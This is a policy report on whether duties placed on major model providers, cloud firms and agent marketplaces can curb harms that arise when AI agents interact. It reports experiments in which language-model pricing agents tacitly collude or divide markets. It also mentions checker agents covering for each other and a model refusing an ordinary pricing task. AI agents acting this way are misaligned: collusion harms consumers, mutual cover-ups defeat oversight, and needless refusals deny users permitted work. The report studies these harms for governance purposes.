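# Can duties on a few central actors address harms that emerge from AI interaction?

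## What a central actor is and which harms come from AI interaction

An interaction harm is a harm that two or more AI systems produce together and that testing each system alone would not reveal. For example, pricing programs at rival shops may drift towards the same high price. Different parties usually run the systems, so nobody is clearly in charge of them all, and lawmakers have to decide whom to hold responsible. One proposal is to place legal duties on central actors, the few companies whose models, computing services or trading platforms the other parties depend on. Critics reply that these companies cannot see or control what happens among the many businesses that rely on them.

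### A purchase between two agents

Suppose a furniture maker has an AI agent buy its hinges. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. The hinge supplier has its own selling agent. The buyer's agent runs on a model from OpenAI and the seller's on one from Google. The two agents trade offers on quantity and price until they reach a deal or give up.

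Buyers already commonly use AI agents to negotiate. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Maersk and Vodafone also run AI negotiators at scale, on binding terms. It is rarer for both sides to use agents that have wide freedom to act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, and found that most limit their outward-facing agents to narrow jobs with strict guardrails.

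The best evidence on what happens when both sides delegate is experimental. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how strong demand for the product was, and the seller did not. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a game-theoretic benchmark of 1.25. If waiting costs money, that delay destroys 21% to 34% of the value the pair could have shared. The weakest models also signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. These figures are not estimates of Walmart's losses, because Liang and Xu deliberately left out the safeguards of real procurement systems, such as human sign-off, and treat the cost of delay as a stress test.

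A buying agent that signs at a loss has a defect, which its owner could probably find by testing that agent. The wasted rounds come from the interaction between the two agents.

Capable agents that follow their rules can also produce a bad joint outcome. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models two agents that follow the same fairness rule and still fail to trade, because each applies the rule to its own estimate of what the goods are worth. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose hinges cost $60 to make and both agents have orders to split the gain equally. The seller's agent estimates that the buyer values the hinges at $100, so it asks for $80. The buyer's agent puts the value at $78, so it will pay only $69. They make no deal, although any price between $60 and $78 would have left both companies better off.

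More information does not always help, either. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that car-buying negotiations failed 22% of the time when the selling agents knew the buyer's priorities, up from 13% when they did not. The study was for Salesforce, which sells business agents.

No one has both sides' information about the hinge deal, so no one was well placed to notice it going wrong. The furniture maker and the supplier each have their own agent's log, but not the other's instructions or costs. OpenAI receives whatever text the buyer's agent sends to its model, including the supplier's offers, and Google receives the equivalent text from the supplier's agent. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-organisational opacity", meaning that each organisation's logs and monitoring stay on its own side of the boundary and are not combined by default. Either company could have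 insisted on human approval before signing. After signing, neither can undo the contract alone, which Reid and colleagues list as a separate risk factor, "cross-boundary irreversibility". The two model providers could have cut off their customers at any moment, but had no reason to.

### Who counts as a hub

A provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others, as OpenAI and Google do here. A deployer is a person or organisation that puts an AI system to use, as the furniture maker and the supplier do. A hub is a central actor whose model, service or infrastructure many others depend on, and who can be identified and reached by law. An anonymous programmer whose published model runs on a million computers is central in a technical sense, but is not a hub, because no court can send that person an order.

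A hub duty applies only to hubs and might require them to test a model before release, monitor its use, report incidents or cut off access. An ecosystem-wide duty applies to everyone who takes part in an activity, whatever their size, as traffic rules apply to both haulage firms and cyclists.

Five sorts of company are the usual candidates for hub duties.

| Candidate hub | What passes through it | What it can switch off |
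| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The requests and answers of every customer who uses the model on the provider's own service | A customer's access, or a model version for everyone |
| Cloud company | Customers' identities and the amount of computing they rent; as a rule it does not read the content | The rented machines and whatever runs on them |
| Agent marketplace | Listings, offers, messages between the two sides, completed deals | One agent, one trade, or all trading on the platform |
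| Payment network | Payer, payee, amount and time, but not the bargaining before the payment | A payment or an account |
| Operator of a tool registry (a directory where agents find software tools to use) | Each tool's description, publisher and version | The listing, though not copies that users have already installed |

The roles overlap, since Amazon and Microsoft both rent out computing and supply ready-made agents. The five candidates differ most in whether they stand between the two parties or behind one of them. A model provider or cloud company stands behind its own customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies should act as intermediaries that keep records, verify customers' identities and classify workloads. But it focuses on the most advanced AI models, and knowing that a customer runs a large workload reveals very little about a negotiation over the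 price of hinges.

A marketplace platform stands between the parties. It can require a single message format, confine agents to channels it monitors, and tag each piece of data with its origin so that investigators can trace errors. Reid and colleagues include all three among the controls available to a shared framework. But these controls don't apply outside the platform, and some agents interact on the open internet under no common rules.

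### Three kinds of interaction harm

In a common-cause harm, many systems make the same error because they share a model or component. If a hundred insurers run their claims agents on one model that takes a certain forged invoice layout for genuine, a forger who finds this weakness once can use it against all of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this "monoculture collapse". Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that only well-resourced companies can pay for cutting-edge models, so a small number of similar models is likely to power many agents. Common-cause harm is a borderline case under the definition, because a careful test of one insurer's agent might well expose the flaw, but not that the other ninety-nine agents share it. An insurer generally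 cannot know which model its competitors use.

Steps that are harmless alone can also combine to cause harm, which is called compositional harm. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) develops this idea for privacy. Each step must be lawful in itself and necessary to the harm, so that removing any one would have kept the information from reaching the point where it hurt someone. For example, a gym's booking agent might share attendance records with a fitness app, whose agent turns them into a health score for a data broker. An insurer's agent then buys the score and raises the member's premium. If every transfer has a legal basis, an auditor who examines only one of these companies will correctly find nothing wrong. Hammond and colleagues describe a more serious case in chemistry. If separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals were joined into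 one workflow, they could design dangerous compounds far beyond the ability of any single tool.

A strategic harm occurs when agents serving different parties reach a bad joint outcome, such as price collusion or a race that nobody gains from. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive price-setting software in 2017. In the studies that Hammond and colleagues review, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing sellers. Such software is much simpler than today's agents, yet it can learn that matching a rival's high price is profitable, even if nobody intended it to. The failed hinge deal is also a strategic harm, though a small one.

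Hammond and colleagues sort the field differently. They look at what the agents are after and whether anyone wants them to cooperate, and arrive at three failure types:

- Miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but cannot align their behaviour. In one of their own tests, two models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. With no special training the pair failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After the researchers had trained one model on American rules (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull over to the left), the pair failed in 31 of 40.
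- Conflict, in which agents with different but overlapping goals end up with an outcome that someone could have improved for one party at no cost to another. The word covers war, but also an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.
- Collusion, in which agents cooperate where cooperation is unwelcome, as between competitors in a market.

The two classifications only partly overlap. Strategic harm includes conflict and most collusion. An exception is collusion within a single party, as when a company sets one agent to check another and the two cover for each other. Miscoordination is usually compositional, since the American rule and the Indian rule are each safe on their own roads. Hammond and colleagues place common-cause harm under network effects, which they treat as a risk factor, a condition that makes failures more likely, rather than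 as one of the three failure types.

Their scheme suits a designer who wants to know which incentives to repair. A lawmaker choosing whom to put under a duty would find it more useful to ask where the evidence of a harm is. For a common-cause harm, the provider holds much of the evidence and knows who its customers are. For a compositional harm, the evidence is in the sequence, which is scattered across several companies. For a strategic harm, it is in prices and in the instructions each party gave its agent, and no model provider sees all of those unless every party is its customer.

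### The objection, taken as two claims

Critics who say that hubs cannot deal with interaction harms usually do not separate two claims. The first is that hubs lack visibility, meaning access to the information needed to recognise that a harm is forming or has occurred. The second is that they lack control, meaning the power to prevent, stop or repair the harm.

The visibility claim is that no hub has enough information about how agents interact. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) argues that when the relation among agents produces a harm, responsibility cannot be determined by collecting each party's local logs in isolation. Hammond and colleagues note that measuring how a group of agents behaves may require information about deployed agents that even a provider of some of them cannot get, because the rest belong to someone else.

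The control claim is that a hub could do little about a harm even if it saw it coming. OpenAI can suspend the furniture maker's account, but it cannot control the supplier's agent, and the furniture maker can switch to another model the same day. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its trained parameters are public and anyone can run or change it, the provider has no account to suspend.

A central actor may have control without visibility, or the reverse. A payment network can block a transfer without knowing whether the price behind it was collusive. The developer of an open-weight model may learn from news reports exactly how criminals are using it and have no means of stopping them. Duties on central actors also differ in what they require. A duty to report incidents requires visibility but not control. A duty to cut off an agent when a regulator orders it requires control, and the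 regulator can supply the information. Testing before release requires no view of live traffic, although the testers then have to guess which other agents theirs will meet. Evidence that central actors lack visibility therefore weakens the case for some duties and barely affects the case for others.

Other actors also have only a partial view of agent interactions, so this objection does not show that a duty would work better on them than on hubs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes interacting agents as involving several principals (the parties the agents act for), "each with partial control and partial visibility". The furniture maker sees less of the agent economy than OpenAI does, and can stop less of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes responsibility as spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users,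 and harms as hard to trace to any particular design choice.

### The case for hubs

Hubs are few enough for a regulator to identify them all, and they have technical skill and money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests allocating liability by three factors: an actor's access to information about the agent, such as safety test results; its ability to alter the agent's design or operation; and the técnical expertise and money it could put into preventing or repairing harm. A large model provider does well on all three, while a furniture maker does badly on most. The furniture maker does know what it told its agent to do, however, and OpenAI may never have looked at those instructions.

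Hubs are also upstream, so one change at the provider reaches every deployer downstream. They already use that position to make rules. In the interviews behind *No One to Blame* (2026), a pattern emerges in which dominant model providers set terms for deployers, infrastructure vendors shape what accountability is technically possible, and platforms define their own compliance standards. One researcher interviewed doubted that anyone could rely on such self-imposed rules to hold the companies accountable. On this view, a hub duty attaches public obligations to private power that already exists, rather than creating a new centre of power.

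There is also some reason to be wary when a hub says it cannot see what is happening. Companies can arrange their supply chains in ways that make it unclear who is responsible, and *Governing AI Agents* cites work by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues suggesting that some may do so on purpose. What a hub can see also depends partly on what it has built. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared systems, external to the agents, that would trace actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harmful actions. With such systems, somebody could match the buyer's half of the hinge negotiation to the seller's. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build the parts that bring in revenue, such as protocols that let agents communicate, and to build too few tools for monitoring and incident reporting.

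## Formal arguments: how much one actor can see and control

### The problem of many hands

The worry that responsibility gets lost among many participants is older than AI agents. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson 2014, first published in 1980) pointed out that many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues 2022), she took blame to require both that someone caused a harm and that the action was faulty. When many people build and run a system, it is hard to trace who caused what.

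*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the usual conditions for responsibility in more detail. A person is responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened without their act or omission and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. When the rival shops' prices drift upwards together, each shop can plead ignorance because it never saw the other's instructions, and the model provider can say that it set no prices. The shops control the instructions and the provider controls the model, but none of them knows enough to see the whole interaction.

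Thompson does not accept every such excuse. If "someone else would have done it" excuses one participant, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance is no excuse either if a competent person would have known that this kind of mistake was likely, even without foreseeing the particular mistake. A provider with thousands of customers running pricing agents could hardly claim to be unaware that they might collude. But Thompson concedes that the harm may still be greater than the sum of what individuals can fairly be blamed for.

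How serious the problem is for hubs depends on how finely knowledge and control are divided. Some simple calculations give an idea.

### What a provider can learn from its own log

Two companies send each other orders electronically. Each has an agent that must decide whether to switch to a new message format tonight. Orders go through if both agents switch or neither does, but get lost if only one switches. Suppose each agent decides by tossing a fair coin, neither tells the other its decision, and they run on models from different providers.

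Before anyone reads a log, the chance that the orders get lost is one half. Suppose the first provider reads its log and finds that its agent moved. The orders then get lost if the other agent stayed, which has a chance of one half. If the first provider finds instead that its agent stayed, the orders get lost if the other agent moved, and the chance is again one half. Either way, the provider learns nothing from its log about whether the orders get lost, and neither does the second provider from its own. Anyone with both logs would know for certain.

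Even an actor that sees most of the agents may be unable to tell whether harm occurred. Suppose ten agents each independently have a one-half chance of acting, and harm occurs whenever an odd number of them act. Someone with the logs of nine agents would still put the chance of harm at one half.

However, this is the worst case. If each agent moves with a probability of 90%, the chance of harm is initially 18%. It falls to 10% if the first provider finds that its agent moved and rises to 90% if it finds that its agent stayed, so one log is now very informative. Most real harms also depend on how many agents act, rather than on whether the number is odd. Suppose a market crashes when at least six of ten trading agents sell, and each independently sells with a probability of 50%. The tenth log then matters only if exactly five of the other nine agents sold, so about three quarters of the time,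 nine logs are enough to determine whether the market crashes.

The coin example also assumes that the agents don't communicate. In the hinge negotiation, by contrast, OpenAI received both the buyer's and the supplier's offers. Both companies will also notice once the orders have gone missing. The coin example is therefore mainly an argument against a duty to detect a harm while it is forming, and a much weaker argument against a duty to investigate afterwards.

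Running more monitors may not make up for a provider's partial view, as Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. (Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.) Monitors that all run on the same model tend to miss the same things. When the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging a hundred of them is about as accurate as averaging four independent ones.

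### How often one provider has the whole interaction

If a provider runs a share *s* of all agents, and agents meet at random, the chance that all *k* agents in an interaction belong to that provider is *s* to the power *k*. Adding up these chances for every provider gives the share of interactions that involve only one provider's agents.

In a hypothetical market, four providers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. For pairs of agents, the sum of the squared shares is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 30%. For groups of three, the sum of the cubed shares is 0.064 + 0.027 + 0.008 + 0.001, or 10%.

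| Agents in the interaction | Wholly inside one provider | Largest provider runs at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30% | 64% |
| 3 | 10% | 78% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 92% |

As interactions grow, the largest provider takes part in nearly all of them but has very few in full.

The calculation assumes that each agent runs on a single provider's model and that market shares measure appearances in interactions, not revenue. It also assumes, optimistically, that the provider can connect the logs of two different customers and that its contracts and privacy law allow this. Finally, it assumes that agents meet regardless of provider, though agents from the same provider could meet more or less often than chance would predict.

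Agents may cluster by provider, for instance because a company builds all the agents in a team on one model. If half of all interactions stay inside one provider and the other half are random, the share inside a single provider rises to 65% for pairs and 55% for groups of three. But if retailers favour one provider and their suppliers another, negotiations between them may never fall inside a single provider. Clustering is probably strongest within companies, whereas price collusion and failed deals occur between them, so clustering may help a regulator least with the interactions that most need oversight.

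This applies to model providers acting separately, not to marketplaces, which stand between the two sides. If the four providers pooled their logs, the combined logs would cover every pair.

### A race that no provider can stop alone

A provider may be unable to stop a harm even if it can foresee it. Suppose companies' agents compete for scarce freight space. A cautious agent asks a person before it commits, and a fast agent commits at once. Each cell below gives the payoff to company A, then to company B.

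| | B is cautious | B is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A is fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Company A does better with a fast agent whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B doesn't use one, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both choose fast agents and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had done so. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

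Suppose the provider with 40% of the market makes all its agents cautious, while everyone else's stay fast. Under random matching, its customers meet another cautious agent 40% of the time and earn 1.2 on average. Other providers' customers earn 5 in 40% of their encounters and 1 in the rest, or 2.6 on average. The cautious provider's customers are slightly better off than before, when everyone earned 1, but each could more than double its earnings by switching provider. As they leave, the cautious share shrinks, and once it drops below a third, those who stay earn less than 1.

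A larger provider would have the same problem. If a share *s* of companies is cautious, cautious companies earn 3*s* and fast ones earn 1 + 4*s*, so fast companies always earn 1 + *s* more. Only the cost of switching could keep the provider's customers from leaving.

If the law makes every provider's agents cautious, all companies earn 3 and none can switch to a faster provider. Such a rule is still a hub duty, since it binds four providers rather than thousands of deployers. The race game is therefore an argument against leaving restraint to individual hubs or regulating only some of them, not against hub duties in general. However, the rule fails if companies can easily run a fast model themselves.

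The payoffs cover only the two companies. If being "fast" means undercutting a rival's price, the companies each earn 3 by acting as a cartel, and their customers pay higher prices. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide which races to stop.

Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result by modeling a network of 200 firms that can pass harm to one another. Each firm chooses how much to spend on prevention and ignores the damage it may do to others. Its best choice does not depend on what the others choose, so bringing the firms together to coordinate would achieve nothing. When Nagaraj and Lee require each firm to spend the amount that is best for the whole network, expected harm falls by 39.1%. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the size of this effect means little. The more useful finding is that firms whose harm can reach more of the others underspend by more. The requirement therefore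 covers every firm, but the best-connected ones must increase their spending the most.

### Faults in a shared model

Hub duties are much better suited to common-cause harm. The provider of the model that the hundred insurers share can correct it once for all of them, without knowing what their agents say to each other.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding more users does not dilute a fault in a shared AI model. In their formal model, an agent's harm comes partly from its own errors, which are independent of other agents' errors, and partly from a shock that hits all the agents together when the AI model they share fails. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

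In the paper's example, an agent's own errors cause an average loss of 0.15. A failure of the shared model adds a loss of 1 and happens 3% of the time, so the expected loss per agent is 0.18. As the number of agents grows, the loss from their separate errors averages out to 0.15 per agent. The worst 5% of cases then consist of the 3% in which the model fails, with a loss of 1.15 per agent, and 2% that are ordinary cases, with a loss of 0.15. They average 0.75, about four times the expected loss.

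Risk here is measured over the worst fraction *q* of cases. If a shared failure causes a loss of *M* with probability *p*, where *p* is no larger than *q*, and independent errors cause a loss of *μ*, the risk approaches *Mp*/*q* + *μ* as agents are added. Adding agents therefore does not remove the risk from the shared failure. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, the risk was 0.752. Without the shared failure, it falls towards 0.15 as the number of agents grows.

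Nagaraj and Lee find only two ways to lower this floor for irreversible harms, such as a settled payment. One is to prevent the action, for example by removing the agent's power to make large payments. The other is to reduce the share of agents exposed to the common fault. Halving the risk that remains after prevention has the same effect as halving the exposed share. Monitoring makes no difference, partly because their model assumes that reviewers act only after the irreversible step. The result supports duties to test and restrict a model before release more than duties to monitor it in use.

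They also argue that a shared provider becomes a more attractive target as more institutions depend on it, and that no single customer can pay for its defences on behalf of all. They therefore argue for designating such providers as critical suppliers and supervising them. But central repair is also risky, because a faulty update reaches every user by the same route as a good one. Nagaraj and Lee count bad updates among the common shocks.

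Agents can also fail together when they run on different models. In another theorem, Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents imitate each other. Each agent copies 10% of the average harmful behaviour around it in calm conditions and 60% under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. The average harm per agent rises from 0.167 in calm periods to 0.375 in stressed ones, however many agents there are. In the worst 5% of cases it averages 0.292, compared with 0.173 overall.

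Limiting how far agents defer to each other under stress would remove this risk. Dividing them into groups with separate environments would also remove it, but more slowly. Correcting a model, or making companies use different ones, would not. A marketplace could set rules on deference and grouping for its own platform, and deployers could write them into their agents' instructions. But nobody has yet shown that AI agents imitate each other more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture.

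### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a much stronger claim about responsibility. They set out to prove that in some groups of people and AI agents, no way of dividing responsibility can be legitimate. They ask for four things, which they treat as axioms:

- Attributability: a participant bears responsibility only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
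- Foreseeability: a participant's share of responsibility is no larger than the probability it could have given to the outcome when it acted.
- Non-vacuity: at least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. In one such loop, a diagnostic agent informs a treatment agent, a doctor reviews the recommendation, and the doctor's response goes back to the diagnostic agent. The theorem does not apply if officials only read an agent's reports and then decide, however independent the agent is, because there is no loop.

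The other condition is a high level of autonomy. To measure it, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 for each AI agent in such loops, then take the lowest product. The first number measures how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The threshold for the lowest product is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest loop. For a loop of three, it is about 0.67.

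The proof starts from outcomes that depend only on the members of the loop. By attributability, nobody else can bear responsibility for them. Each member has to predict partly unpredictable agents, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that if autonomy is *A*, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*. By the foreseeability axiom, the members' shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). When autonomy is above the threshold, this total is less than 1, which contradicts completeness. In a loop of three with an autonomy of 0.7, for example, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so at least 10% is left over.

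Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented hospital has an autonomy of 0.175, far below the threshold, and their invented trading system is just under it at 0.621. They also generated 3,000 random groups, each with five people and five AI agents. Responsibility was left over in every group that was above the threshold and had a suitable loop, and in no group below the threshold. This result was guaranteed, because they calculated the leftover share with the formula from the proof. They say that the test checks the model's internal consistency, not its fit to real systems.

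The step about foresight has a gap. Someone who cannot predict the agents at all can still estimate the outcome's probability from how often such outcomes happen, and that estimate need not be near zero. If a loop of trading agents misprices something nine days out of ten, everyone in it can expect a mispricing tomorrow, however independent the agents are. Three members could then each bear a third of the responsibility without breaking any of the axioms.

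The foreseeability axiom itself causes the problem for rare harms. Suppose a driver reads a text message at the wheel, knowing this carries a 1% risk of a crash, and knocks down a street lamp with nobody else involved. Under the axiom, the driver can bear at most 1% of the responsibility, and no one bears the other 99%. So the four axioms already conflict in an ordinary case of carelessness, without an AI agent or a feedback loop. Courts do not usually reason this way, and neither does Thompson, who asks whether a competent person would have expected mistakes of that kind.

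### What the theorem means for hub duties

Even if the proof were sound, it would not rule out most hub duties. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm it caused even if it was careful and could not have foreseen the harm. This drops the foreseeability axiom, and a legislature can easily satisfy the other three by assigning all responsibility to one participant that contributed to the outcome.

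Attributability may not protect a model provider, even one that is not part of the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold the agents' decision rules fixed when they ask whether an outsider made a difference, but a provider helps to write those rules when it trains the model, and it can often change them later. In their terms, it could well have contributed. The law can also hold an actor accountable on grounds other than causation. Cooper and colleagues note that societies sometimes hold an actor accountable because it has money, can explain what happened or holds a certain position, even if it was not directly responsible.

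Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem concerns responsibility divided among individuals. To get around it, they also suggest developing a method for assigning responsibility to coalitions, building on courts' existing ability to hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that can't be divided among them.

More importantly, assigning a duty to prevent harm is different from dividing blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes responsibility as blame and punishment from a "positive" kind, which consists of duties that come with a role. Under Thompson's similar proposal, "prospective design responsibility", an organisation that has had a failure appoints particular people to monitor its structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when necessary. If they neglect this, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many people again contribute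 to the next disaster. Likewise, a regulator can check whether a provider tested its model before release without having to work out anyone's share of a later harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves advise limiting agents' autonomy or avoiding small feedback loops, and the law could require a hub to do either.

*No One to Blame* argues that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. This sounds like the theorem, but the argument applies only while the arrangement stays the same. In the paper's account, being accountable is a status that institutions create, like being a company director. A law that gives a hub this status therefore changes the arrangement, provided the hub can answer questions and bear the consequences, which an AI agent cannot do.

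A duty that the law can assign will not necessarily work. Thompson warns that penalties are less likely to be effective if those who face them cannot reasonably see themselves as responsible. Thompson also wants overseers to be knowledgeable and independent, but finds that these aims conflict because insiders have the best knowledge. A model provider knows its agents better than a regulator does, but it profits from their use.

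In the coin example, strict liability would give both providers a reason to build agents that announce format changes before making them, although it would not help either provider predict which nights orders will get lost.

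## Laboratory experiments with interacting AI agents

Researchers have let language models run competing shops, divide up markets and share a fishery in simulations. Three things about each experiment matter for duties on central actors: whether testing a single agent would have revealed the harm, whether the agents shared a model or came from several providers, and whether changing the model or changing the shared environment reduced the harm.

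### High prices without instructions to collude

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two AI agents rival products to sell for 300 rounds. In each round, both agents set a price, then learned both prices and their own sales and profit. They could not exchange messages and did not know how demand depended on price. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation with the competitor. Each agent also wrote notes that it received in the next round.

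A unit costs $1 to make. If each seller chooses its most profitable price given the other's price in a single round, both charge $1.47, the competitive price in this market. One company that owned both products would charge about $1.92.

OpenAI's GPT-4 ran both sellers, in 21 runs with each of two prompts. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. The first prompt included an instruction not to "undermine profitability", and joint profits came close to monopoly level. The second included a reminder that a seller who undercuts its competitor usually sells more, and the average price was still $1.69.

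The first prompt may have suggested the outcome, since an agent could read it as a warning against price cuts. That cannot explain the high prices under the second prompt, which comes close to recommending undercutting. But this second result seems to depend on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices rose above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt, but in only 29% with the second.

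Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by about 4 cents on average. The written reasoning therefore affects prices, though a single sentence has only a small effect.

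Testing one agent alone would have missed the problem. Fish and colleagues first had several models set prices for a shop with no competitor, and chose GPT-4 because it was the only one that found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. A high price is the right answer in that test, so an agent can pass it and later keep prices high against a competitor. Asking the model doesn't reveal the problem either, because ChatGPT's answer to the researchers was that it would not help form a cartel. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, citing concerns about manipulating prices, although it had no competitor to collude with.

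A provider can still find this harm without access to anyone else's agents by having two copies of its own model compete, as Fish and colleagues did.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so Fish and colleagues ran the first prompt again in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price over 21 runs was $1.79. A more lasting limitation is that the market is simple, with two sellers, no new entrants and customers who follow a formula. The effect persisted with random changes in demand and differences in product quality, but these figures can't be used to predict how much real prices would rise.

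### When the sellers differ

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, because competing shops rarely use identical agents. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. The agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers told "patient" agents to value future profits almost as much as present ones, and short-sighted agents to consider only the current round.

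| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ in patience or information, and that it breaks down with five sellers. But they compare the five-seller price of $1.51 with the competitive price for two sellers, which makes it look closer to competitive than it is. By their own demand formula, five competing sellers would charge about $1.31, so $1.51 is about 15% above the competitive price. The $1.51 is also an average of the lowest price in each run, so the other sellers charged at least as much.

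The other differences between agents gave less protection against high prices with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In five runs of each combination, two patient agents set prices 57% above the competitive level. Prices were still 36% above that level when one agent was short-sighted, and 42% above it when one agent did not have the other's past prices.

The size comparison used two versions of DeepSeek-R1, so it does not show what happens when sellers use models from different providers. The best evidence on mixed providers comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). In its simulation, two firms can make the same two products and decide how much of each to produce. They can avoid competing by dividing the market, so that each makes mainly one product. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had already found that language models divide markets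 this way without instructions to collude.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok-4 Fast against themselves and each other, 15 times per pair. They scored each run for market division, from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe). Without any rule against collusion, the same-model pairs averaged 2.98 and the mixed pairs 3.22.

Using models from several providers did not protect the market in this game. Testing a model against itself would also have given its provider fair warning of what happens against other companies' models.

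### One model, different results

Much depends on how a company sets up its agent. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so ordinary pricing algorithms usually end up charging little more than cost. They compared two main ways of using a language model:

- The agent sees the full price history, including the competitor's prices, and sets a new price every round.
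- The agent sees only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds it gives the odds of charging each possible price, and a program draws the prices from those odds.

When both sellers used the first set-up, consumers kept only 15% of the gains from trade. When both used the second, consumers kept 95%.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with gentler competition, running each version five times. Whether the agent gave a single price or odds made no difference. Hiding the competitor's prices and replacing the full history with a summary each roughly halved the rise in prices above the competitive level. These estimates are rough because results varied widely from run to run.

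Hiding sellers' prices from each other's agents may not prevent high prices when the sellers use different set-ups. In one run, an agent that could not see its competitor's prices still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the competitor kept its own price high. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, compared with a competitive price of at most about 0.13 and a ceiling of 0.36. When both agents could see prices, the average was nearly 0.36. These mixed markets used Gemini 3 Flash, with a single run of each combination. High prices also appeared in single runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

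The shop, or sometimes the marketplace where it sells, normally decides what price history an agent receives and how often it sets a price, rather than the model provider. Bichler and colleagues conclude that testing a model with one prompt, in one market or against one opponent is not enough. They want tests to vary the set-up too, and companies to log what their agents saw and did. If the agent runs on the provider's service, the provider receives the price history with each request, so it could at least recognise a risky set-up.

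Average prices are not enough to detect the harm once agents are deployed, because the same average can come from two sellers that both keep prices high or from one that keeps them high while the other repeatedly undercuts it. An investigator needs the price of each transaction in order, which a marketplace has but a model provider usually does not.

### Instructions compared with market rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues come closest to comparing a change to the agents with a change to the market. In one version of their simulation, each agent's prompt included a ban on collusion and market division. In another, a program monitored how much each firm produced and responded to signs of collusion, first with a warning and then with a fine of 35% of a round's profit, rising to 100% for repeated violations. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market. Each version was run 90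 times.

| Rule | Average score | Runs with severe market division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in each prompt | 3.02 | 44% |
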